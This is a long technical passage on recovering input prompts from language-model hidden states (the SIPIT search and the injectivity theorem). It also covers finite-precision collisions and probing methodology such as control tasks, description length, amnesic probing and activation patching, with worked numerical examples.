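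### Searching one token at a time

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits a given state, but it doesn't give a practical way to find it. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, too many to test each one. SIPIT makes the search manageable by using the hidden states at every position. Later tokens can't affect earlier states, so it can recover the tokens one at a time from left to right.

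For example, suppose that the vocabulary contains only "dog", "barks" and "purrs", and that the observed hidden states for a two-token prompt are (1.0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.9). The search runs each candidate through the model and compares the results. These are invented values:

| Candidate | State as the first token | State as the second token, after "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.5) |
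| barks | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.9) |
| purrs | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.7) |

Only "dog" matches the first observed state. The search keeps "dog" and tries each token in the second position. Only "barks" matches the second state, so the prompt was "dog barks".

If T is the number of tokens in the prompt and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, the search needs at most T × |V| tests. That is 6 tests in this example and 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 for a 20-token prompt in GPT-2. The running time also depends on the model and the chosen layer, since each test requires running the model up to that layer.

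SIPIT also tolerates some noise in the observed states. For a given prefix π, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates:

Δ = min ‖h(π, v) − h(π, v′)‖, over all v ≠ v′ in V

The search is certain to recover the input if the error at every position is less than Δ/2. After "dog", the closest candidates are "barks" and "purrs", which are 0.2 apart, so the error must stay below 0.1. An observed state of (0.4, 0.82) is closer to "barks", but (0.4, 0.78) is closer to "purrs". A mistake at one position also tends to cause more mistakes later, because the algorithm tests every later candidate after the wrong prefix.

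Finding Δ requires running the whole vocabulary through the model. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token matches, or setting it in advance using hidden states from known texts.

SIPIT's speed depends on the order in which it tries the candidates. It starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and computes how to change this vector to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one. After each adjustment, it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. This ordering doesn't affect the upper bound, because SIPIT never tries a token twice at the same position.

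### Recovery experiments

SIPIT recovered every token in all the experiments Nikolaou and colleagues report. The models date from 2019 to 2024, and the times are averages per prompt on one A100 GPU.

| Model | Prompts | Recovered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 passages of 100 tokens from its training data | 100% | 146 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 passages of 100 tokens from Wikipedia | 100% | 129 s |
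| GPT-2 | 50 strings of 100 random tokens | 100% | 107 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 s |

On the 20-token prompts, trying candidates in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds on average. A random search has to test about half the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 500,000 candidates per prompt, so each test took less than 8 milliseconds. If SIPIT's tests take at least as long, it tried at most about 180 candidates per position. On Mistral and Llama, SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

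Nikolaou and colleagues also tested HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method, which recovered nothing in over 6,000 seconds. This is a weak comparison because they had to adapt the method from models that combine images and text.

Unlike the trained decoders discussed earlier, which can fill in likely words, SIPIT uses no information about which words are likely. The difference shows in the results for random strings of tokens, which SIPIT recovered slightly faster than real passages. When it returns "barks", it is because that word reproduces the observed state, regardless of how predictable the word was.

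The experiments with 4-bit weights are less informative about noise than they seem. Nikolaou and colleagues say that rounding the weights corrupts the hidden states. But if the search used the same rounded model that produced the states, as the description suggests, the correct token would still match exactly. Taking states from the rounded model and searching with the original one, or vice versa, would be a better test.

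### The last state alone

SIPIT requires the model's weights up to some layer and the hidden state at every position in that layer. Badger's decoders received only the state at the last position. Since the layers add to a token's embedding instead of replacing it, it isn't very surprising that the state at each position identifies its token once the preceding tokens are known.

If only the last state is available, the theorem still guarantees a unique answer, but the search cannot proceed one token at a time. Checking a guess for the first token would require guessing all the others too, so the search would again have to cover the 10⁹⁴ possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) overstates what SIPIT does by describing it as reconstructing the input from the last token's state in linear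 time.

### How far apart the states are

The theorem rules out a distance of exactly zero but sets no minimum. Two states could be 10⁻³⁰ apart, which would satisfy the theorem but make no difference on a real computer. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code. Of the roughly 5 billion pairs, none came closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the smallest distances for four of the models:

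| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but von Strauss found that the hidden states also get longer. After he divided the distances by the hidden states' average length, the separation was roughly constant across layers, so the growth isn't evidence that later layers distinguish prompts more clearly.

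The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues examined were mostly Python snippets that differed only by a few line breaks at the end.

In a more exhaustive test on GPT-2 small and Gemma3-1B, they took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions. They report over 343 billion pairs per model, but this figure fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the 10 prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary gives only about 13 billion pairs across all 10.

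They also tested prompts that lead to the same answer by taking 10,000 Wikipedia passages and ending each with an instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" every time, yet the two closest last-layer states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral, 6.2 in Llama and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini. The state from which the model produces "dog" therefore also depends on the Wikipedia passage, even though the passage is irrelevant to the answer.

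Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits didn't cause collisions either, including in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested. Nikolaou and colleagues write that rounding more than doubles the smallest distance, but in their own results with 4-bit weights, it rose only from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral. The unrounded values also differ from those in the table above, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

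### Finite precision

The theorem treats weights and hidden states as real numbers with infinitely many digits. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that actual transformers use finitely many bits. This makes collisions unavoidable for long prompts. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and specifying one of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits. A prompt of 3,900 tokens is less than a thirtieth of the maximum length the model accepts, but there are already more prompts of that length than possible hidden states, so some of them must share a last-token state.

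This doesn't contradict the collision tests, because nearly all possible prompts are random strings that nobody would write. The limit also applies only to the last state, whereas SIPIT has a separate state for each token.

Some prompts that people might actually write also have final states that are very close together. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that this happens to long prompts that differ only at the end, for instance because one repeats its last token. The final states of such prompts get closer as the prompts get longer, until the difference is too small for floating-point numbers to represent. The paper calls this representational collapse and includes measurements on Gemma 7B, an open model from 2024. The near-identical code files with extra line breaks that Nikolaou and colleagues found are similar pairs. A random sample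 of 100,000 texts is unlikely to contain the worst cases.

Von Strauss tested the effect of precision by rounding the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. He found no exact collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

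Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, which is compatible with von Strauss's result. A model with 4-bit weights still computes finely graded hidden states, whereas von Strauss rounded the states themselves, so each number could take only about 16 values. He also used one scale for a whole layer, which means a few very large numbers can make the rounding steps so wide that most of the others round to the same value.

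Von Strauss also derives a condition under which rounding is safe. If m is the smallest distance between any two states and each state has d numbers, rounding in steps of size δ moves a state by at most √d × δ/2. Two states can't meet if each moves less than half the distance between them, so there are no collisions if

δ < m / √d

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d = 64, so a smallest distance of 0.64 would allow steps of up to 0.01. Larger steps don't necessarily cause collisions, because the formula assumes the worst possible rounding error in every dimension.

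Finite precision also affects the part of the proof about training, because weights on a computer can take only finitely many values and so never have the continuous distribution that the proof requires. Von Strauss says his version of the theorem does not cover low-precision updates or the clipping of large gradients, both of which are common in practice. He trained a small GPT-2 and found that its states stayed about as far apart, relative to their length, as they were before training. This suggests that the idealised result is a good guide to ordinary training, though the evidence comes from one small model.

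### Other search methods

The idea of recovering a prompt from hidden states one token at a time predates SIPIT. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, a method by Rahul Thomas and colleagues (2025) uses a language model to rank the candidates, then scores every token in the vocabulary before choosing one. SIPIT can stop at the first match because the theorem rules out a second exact match. Scoring every token is slower, but it may work better on noisy states because it finds the closest candidate without a tolerance.

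Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that adjusts a continuous vector for up to K steps before testing any tokens. They are interested in privacy, because in some systems a user's device runs part of the model and sends only hidden states to a server. After adjusting the vector, their method tests up to C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to it and accepts the first whose hidden state matches. If none matches, it accepts the nearest token.

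They tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts of 10 tokens. "Exact match" is the share of prompts with every token correct.

| Text | Steps (K) | Candidates (C) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Web pages | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Web pages | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| Web pages | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise in exact match from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, it was about 84%, so each change seems to account for roughly half of the improvement.

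They also ran the published SIPIT code on 100 of the same web prompts. It recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while their own method recovered 73% or 96%, depending on the settings, and took 27 to 47 times as long. This independently confirms SIPIT's results on GPT-2 small. It also shows that a failed recovery is weak evidence that a hidden state lacks information about the input, because SIPIT recovered the prompts from the states where their method failed.

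The most common errors involved words and punctuation such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that the embeddings of frequent words lie close together and are therefore easy to confuse, and that rarer words are easier to recover. This may be true, but these tokens are also the most common in English, so they would top a list of errors even if every token were equally difficult. The roughly 150 failed prompts contained 542 errors, more than three each, so many errors probably followed from an earlier mistake. Each token's failure rate, counting only the first error in each prompt, would be better evidence.

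Searching makes it possible to detect mistakes in the recovered prompt. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model, a fully correct prompt reproduced the observed states with a total error of about 10⁻¹¹, while prompts with a mistake had errors roughly ten billion times larger. A trained decoder doesn't provide this check unless someone also runs its output through the original model.

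### Recovery from untrained networks

The theorem applies to untrained models as well as trained ones, so SIPIT should also be able to recover "a domesticated animal that barks" from the hidden states of a transformer with random weights. All the recovery experiments above used trained models, so they did not test this prediction. Von Strauss's GPT-2 results support it, since the model's states were already well separated before training.

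Random weights contain no information about dogs, definitions or English, so a successful search is no evidence that a model has learned anything. Similarly, an attacker can recover a password from its hash, the scrambled version that a website stores. If the attacker knows the scrambling function, they can apply it to one password after another until the result matches. The hash identifies the password without representing what it means.

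Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. For properties that depend only on the text, this follows from the theorem. The hidden state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines whether the word being defined names an animal. The same is true of every other property of the text, including whether it contains an even number of letters. The theorem therefore can't explain why a probe finds some properties but not others, or why it succeeds at one layer but fails at the next. Those differences depend on how the information is encoded and what a particular probe can extract.

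The argument about collisions probably also applies to Aljaafari and colleagues' token-merging experiments, at least when tokens are merged after the first layer, because adding or averaging hidden states is a real-analytic operation. If so, the merged states almost surely still determine the prompt, even where the model's answer became wrong.

Researchers who want to use recovery to study what a model has learned could repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search recovers the text equally well from both, training can't be the reason the text is recoverable.

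## Whether information in a layer is present, usable or used

Someone who says that the hidden state at "cat" in the prompt "cat is a type of" contains the fact that a cat is an animal may mean that this information is present, usable or used.

A layer's state for the word "cat" may carry the information that a cat is an animal. This information is present if the state determines it. Someone with unlimited time could then compare the state with those of all other words, find that the word was "cat", and look it up in WordNet. The information is usable if a decoder of limited power, such as a linear probe, can extract it from the state. It is used if the model relies on it to answer "animal" and would stop giving that answer if its later layers lost access to the information.

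Whether a model uses information in a layer depends on the prompt. In "cat is spelled with a", the state at "cat" is the same as it would be with any other continuation, because later tokens can't affect it, but predicting the next token doesn't require the category of "cat". Any information the model does use must be usable by its later layers. Those layers can perform computations that a linear probe can't, so a failed probe doesn't rule out use.

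### What every layer keeps

Mutual information, which came up in the deferred-integration account, measures how much a hidden state R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Suppose the only words are "cat", "dog", "hammer" and "chair", all equally common, and T is whether the word names an animal. Without the state, the answer is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(T) is 1 bit. If each word has its own state, knowing the state removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. This value doesn't depend on how hard it is to work out the label from the state.

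The data processing inequality applies to labels too. Computing something from R can't add information about T, so mutual information with T can't rise with depth.

If no two inputs share the same states, it can't fall either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about BERT. They assumed that every hidden state is unique. If S is the sentence and R the full set of its states, then

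I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The left inequality holds because the model computes R from S, and the right one because unique states make it possible, in principle, to compute S from R. The two quantities are therefore equal, so the states contain exactly as much information about grammar, or animals, as the sentence. Five years later, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proved the assumption that states are unique for decoder-only models, with probability 1.

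The states in both the first and last layers of such a model therefore contain the full bit of information about whether "cat" names an animal, even before training.

### What "information loss" can mean

This conflicts with Aljaafari and colleagues' inference, from their token-merging results, that information loss is cumulative. If the representation at every layer, R(l), uniquely determines the prompt, then the information about the next token, I(Y; R(l)), is the same at every layer, and the data processing inequality they cite holds with equality.

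They also write that training minimises H(Y | R(L)), the uncertainty about the next token given the final layer. But if the final layer determines the prompt, this is just the uncertainty about how the prompt continues, which is a property of the language. Training minimises the cross-entropy instead, which has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | R(L)) + D

D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce only D, so it makes the final state easier for the output matrix to decode but adds no information about the next token.

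The drop in accuracy could still reflect a "loss" of usable information. The merged vector for "mammal" may contain enough information to identify the word, but the later layers were trained on three separate vectors and may be unable to extract what they need from one.

Merging could also destroy information, but this is likely only before the first layer, since later merges almost surely leave the prompt recoverable. Dropping the embeddings of "m" and "amm" at that point leaves only "al", and nothing else in the sequence records the missing pieces. Either way, the intervention causes the loss, so the results don't show that information disappears when the model processes text normally.

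To test whether information survives a merge but becomes unusable by the later layers, one could train a copy of those layers on merged states. If the copy regained the original accuracy, the information must have survived. Aljaafari and colleagues apparently fine-tuned the models on unmerged prompts, so their fine-tuning doesn't answer this question.

### Measuring usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Then

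H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](T), over all f in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R)

Here f[R](T) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label after reading the state, and ∅ means it reads nothing. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. The gain described in the section on trained decoders, which compares a decoder's loss with and without the state, is an estimate of usable information.

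A small example shows how a layer can make a fact easier to read without adding information. These hidden states have three numbers each:

| Word | First layer | Second layer | Animal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | yes |
| dog | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | yes |
| hammer | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | no |
| chair | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | no |

In the first layer, the third number is always 0. On a plot of the other two, the animals occupy opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the objects. A linear probe can do no better than give every word a 50% chance of being an animal, so it extracts 0 bits. The second layer adds 1 − |a − b| to the third number, where a and b are the first two. A feedforward network can compute this easily. The third number alone now separates the animals from the objects, so a linear probe can extract the full bit.

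Mutual information is 1 bit in both layers because every word has its own state in each. A probe with a hidden layer could compute 1 − |a − b| itself and extract the full bit from the first layer. If a third layer subtracted the number again, the linear probe would fail there, although the states would still determine the word. A drop in probe accuracy, such as the token erasure at the ends of words, is therefore compatible with the injectivity theorem.

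Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover its contents, but a real reader can learn much more from it once it has been decrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the corresponding point about hidden states, which can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information about it if they encode the label in a very nonlinear way.

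The choice of V can decide the result in advance, especially for relations between words. Suppose a linear probe receives the vectors of two words side by side and computes score(u, v) = p · u + q · v + c. Then, whatever its weights,

score(cat, animal) + score(hammer, tool) = score(cat, tool) + score(hammer, animal)

so it can't give positive scores to both correct pairs and negative scores to both wrong ones. The most it can learn is which words tend to occur in correct pairs. The bilinear probe that Cao and colleagues used doesn't have this limitation. They suspect that placing vectors side by side partly explains why earlier studies found no general geometry for hypernymy, although the studies they list used nonlinear probes, which can combine the two words.

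In a 2025 study, Proietti and Lenci used about 1,000 word pairs to look for a single direction in Llama 2 7B that separates wholes from parts. They found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals. The relation was therefore usable by a single-direction probe within those categories, but not in general.

Researchers can also measure usable information for a single word. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, which can be negative. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 without the state and 0.8 with it, the state contributes log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If the probability with the state is instead 0.2, the contribution is −1.32 bits. An average over many words could hide that a probe works for mammals but fails for insects.

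### Control tasks and selectivity

A trained probe's accuracy depends on both the hidden states and what the probe itself learns from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to separate the two. Their probes used the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 recurrent model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word in newspaper text. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a verb and "dog" always a preposition. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

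| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, a few dozen units at most | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Because it can memorise so well, its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way of restricting a probe, didn't help the probes with hidden layers on this task.

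Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe's extra accuracy there may come from recognising words rather than from any representation of parts of speech.

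Control tasks of this kind need test words that also occur in training. If the training and test sets share no words, as in Diera and Scherp's experiment, no probe can predict a new word's random label, so the control score is at chance by design. For synonym and hypernym probes, keeping the test words and categories out of the training set guards more directly against lexical memorisation.

Later work still assigns random tags in this way, including *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the method seems to fail. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. If a hidden state clearly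 identifies its word, any tag for that word is easier to learn.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Hewitt and Liang also tested untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on these layers, nearly the same as on ELMo's second layer, with a selectivity of 20.6. Random layers can therefore produce fairly high selectivity, probably because the trained vectors below them already contain a lot of information about parts of speech. This result is a reason to be more cautious than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research that treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

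The trained layers add 0.3 points of accuracy and 10.8 points of selectivity here, measured as the difference between the two networks. A baseline with random weights throughout, including the word vectors, would also show what the word vectors contribute.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, she sends the first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The total length is

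L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of classes.

Suppose there are 100 words to label as animals or not. The first 10 labels take 10 bits to encode. If a probe trained on them gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 30 words, those labels take 9.7 bits. If a probe trained on all 40 labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of the remaining 60 words, those take 4.4 bits. The total is about 24 bits, compared with 100 without a probe. A probe that reached the same accuracy more slowly would produce a longer code.

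Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe that had two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave a misleading comparison for the word vectors in eight cases, and code length in none.

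Code length also separates trained layers from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, the researchers kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy in the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. With the word vectors alone, the code was 462,000 bits long, so even the random layers helped, presumably by mixing in information from neighbouring words.

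*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes online coding and a second method, variational coding, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly. Voita and Titov found that the two methods gave similar results. Like selectivity, though, description length measures only how easily a probe can learn the labels, and the model may still not use the property.

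### When a more powerful probe is better

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that simple probes are better in general. A probe's cross-entropy is the true remaining uncertainty plus the probe's own error, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

and a more accurate probe gives a tighter lower bound. If the question is only whether information is present, a powerful probe is therefore legitimate, and handicapping it can only make the estimate worse. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words too.

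Their argument is correct for mutual information, but it makes the measurement less interesting. If hidden states are unique, the answer is known before the experiment, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language rather than the model. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work study how easy the information is to extract.

In their experiments, they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. Multilingual BERT's states left 0.16 bits less uncertainty about part of speech than fastText's fixed word vectors did in English, but 0.06 bits more in Basque. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. Its states can't contain less information than fixed vectors for the same words, because each state is unique and so identifies its word. The information must have been harder for the probes to extract from BERT's states.

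*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds this difficulty into the measure by limiting how much data the reader can learn from. Its definition, like Xu and colleagues', allows processing to increase information.

### Removing a property

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes the direction that the probe relies on from every hidden state, and repeats this until a new linear probe can only guess. The model then continues from the altered states. If u is a direction of length 1, removing it gives

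h′ = h − (u · h) u

If removing a set of directions from a layer damages the model's predictions more than removing the same number of random directions, the model probably relied on something along that set. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal mattered, so usable information isn't necessarily used.

In the four-word example, the direction for "animal" in the second layer is (0, 0, 1). Removing it changes the state for "cat" from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0). A linear probe can no longer find the category, but all four words still have different states, so the information is still present. The model will stop answering "animal" if the later layers read the third number, but it will still answer correctly if one of them recomputes 1 − |a − b|, even if the model normally reads the third number. A null result therefore doesn't prove that the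 model didn't use the information.

A positive result can also mislead. Animals are alive and can move, so a direction that separates them from tools will probably encode those properties too, and the model may have relied on one of them rather than on the category.

None of the four words normally has the state (1, 1, 0) in the second layer, where the third number is always 1 when the first two are equal. The later layers never had to handle this combination during training, so a wrong answer may come from the unfamiliar vector rather than the missing category. Removing a random direction is only a partial control, because it may change the state much less than removing the category does. A better control would change the state by the same amount, but even that might not be enough, since an altered state can have a normal length and still have an unnatural combination of features. The controls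 for token merging have the same limitation.

### Swapping hidden states

Swapping states between prompts, also known as activation patching, avoids artificial vectors. For example, the state at "hammer" in "hammer is a type of" could replace the state at "cat" in "cat is a type of". The effect is

effect = (logit(tool) − logit(animal)) after the swap − the same difference before it

A swap before the first layer is the same as typing a different word, so an effect there is trivial. It is more informative to find the depth at which swaps at "cat" stop working and swaps at the final token start to work, because this suggests where attention has moved the information.

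Swapping the whole state also replaces everything else about the word. The later layers may use the category information in the state, or they may use only the word's identity and compute the category from it. Swapping only the part of the state along the "animal" direction would be more specific, but in the four-word example it would produce (1, 1, 0) again. Swapping in the state for "dog" is a useful comparison because it changes the word but not the category, so the answer should remain "animal".

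Even a complete swap can create a combination of states that no ordinary prompt produces. The inserted vector for "hammer" comes from a real prompt, but by the middle layers, the states at "is" and "a" may already contain traces of "cat".

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether patching with a given state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

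The paper therefore adapts control tasks to this shortcut. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which removes any other difference between successes and failures. The paper scores probes by the chance that they rank a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. At the layers in its main analysis, all 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so the states must contain usable information about whether a patch will work, beyond their position. This doesn't show that the model itself uses the features the probes detect.

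### Claims and controls for each task

The controls in this table address the most likely alternative explanation for a good score.

| Task and readout | Claim it can support | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dictionary, model's answer | The model can get from this definition to the word | New paraphrases and scrambled definitions |
| Inverse dictionary, logit lens | The layer holds the word in the form that the output matrix reads | Ranks of closely related words |
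| Any word task, merged tokens | Later layers can do without the separate states | Random merges of equally many tokens; scores for only the prompts that merging changes |
| Synonym, cosine similarity | The states of synonyms point in similar directions | Antonyms and words on the same topic; standardised dimensions |
| Synonym or hypernym, trained probe | A probe of that kind can extract the relation | New words and categories; reversed pairs for hypernyms; an untrained network |
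| Hypernym, removed direction | The model relies on something along that direction | Random changes of the same size; tasks that don't need the category |
| Hypernym, swapped state | The answer depends on that position at that depth | States of other words in the same category |
| Reconstruction, copying from the prompt | The model can fetch tokens from its context | The same test without the text in the context |
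| Reconstruction, trained decoder | The decoder can extract part of the text from the state | A decoder without the state; states from other texts |
| Reconstruction, search | The states identify the input | An untrained network, if the claim is about what the model learned |
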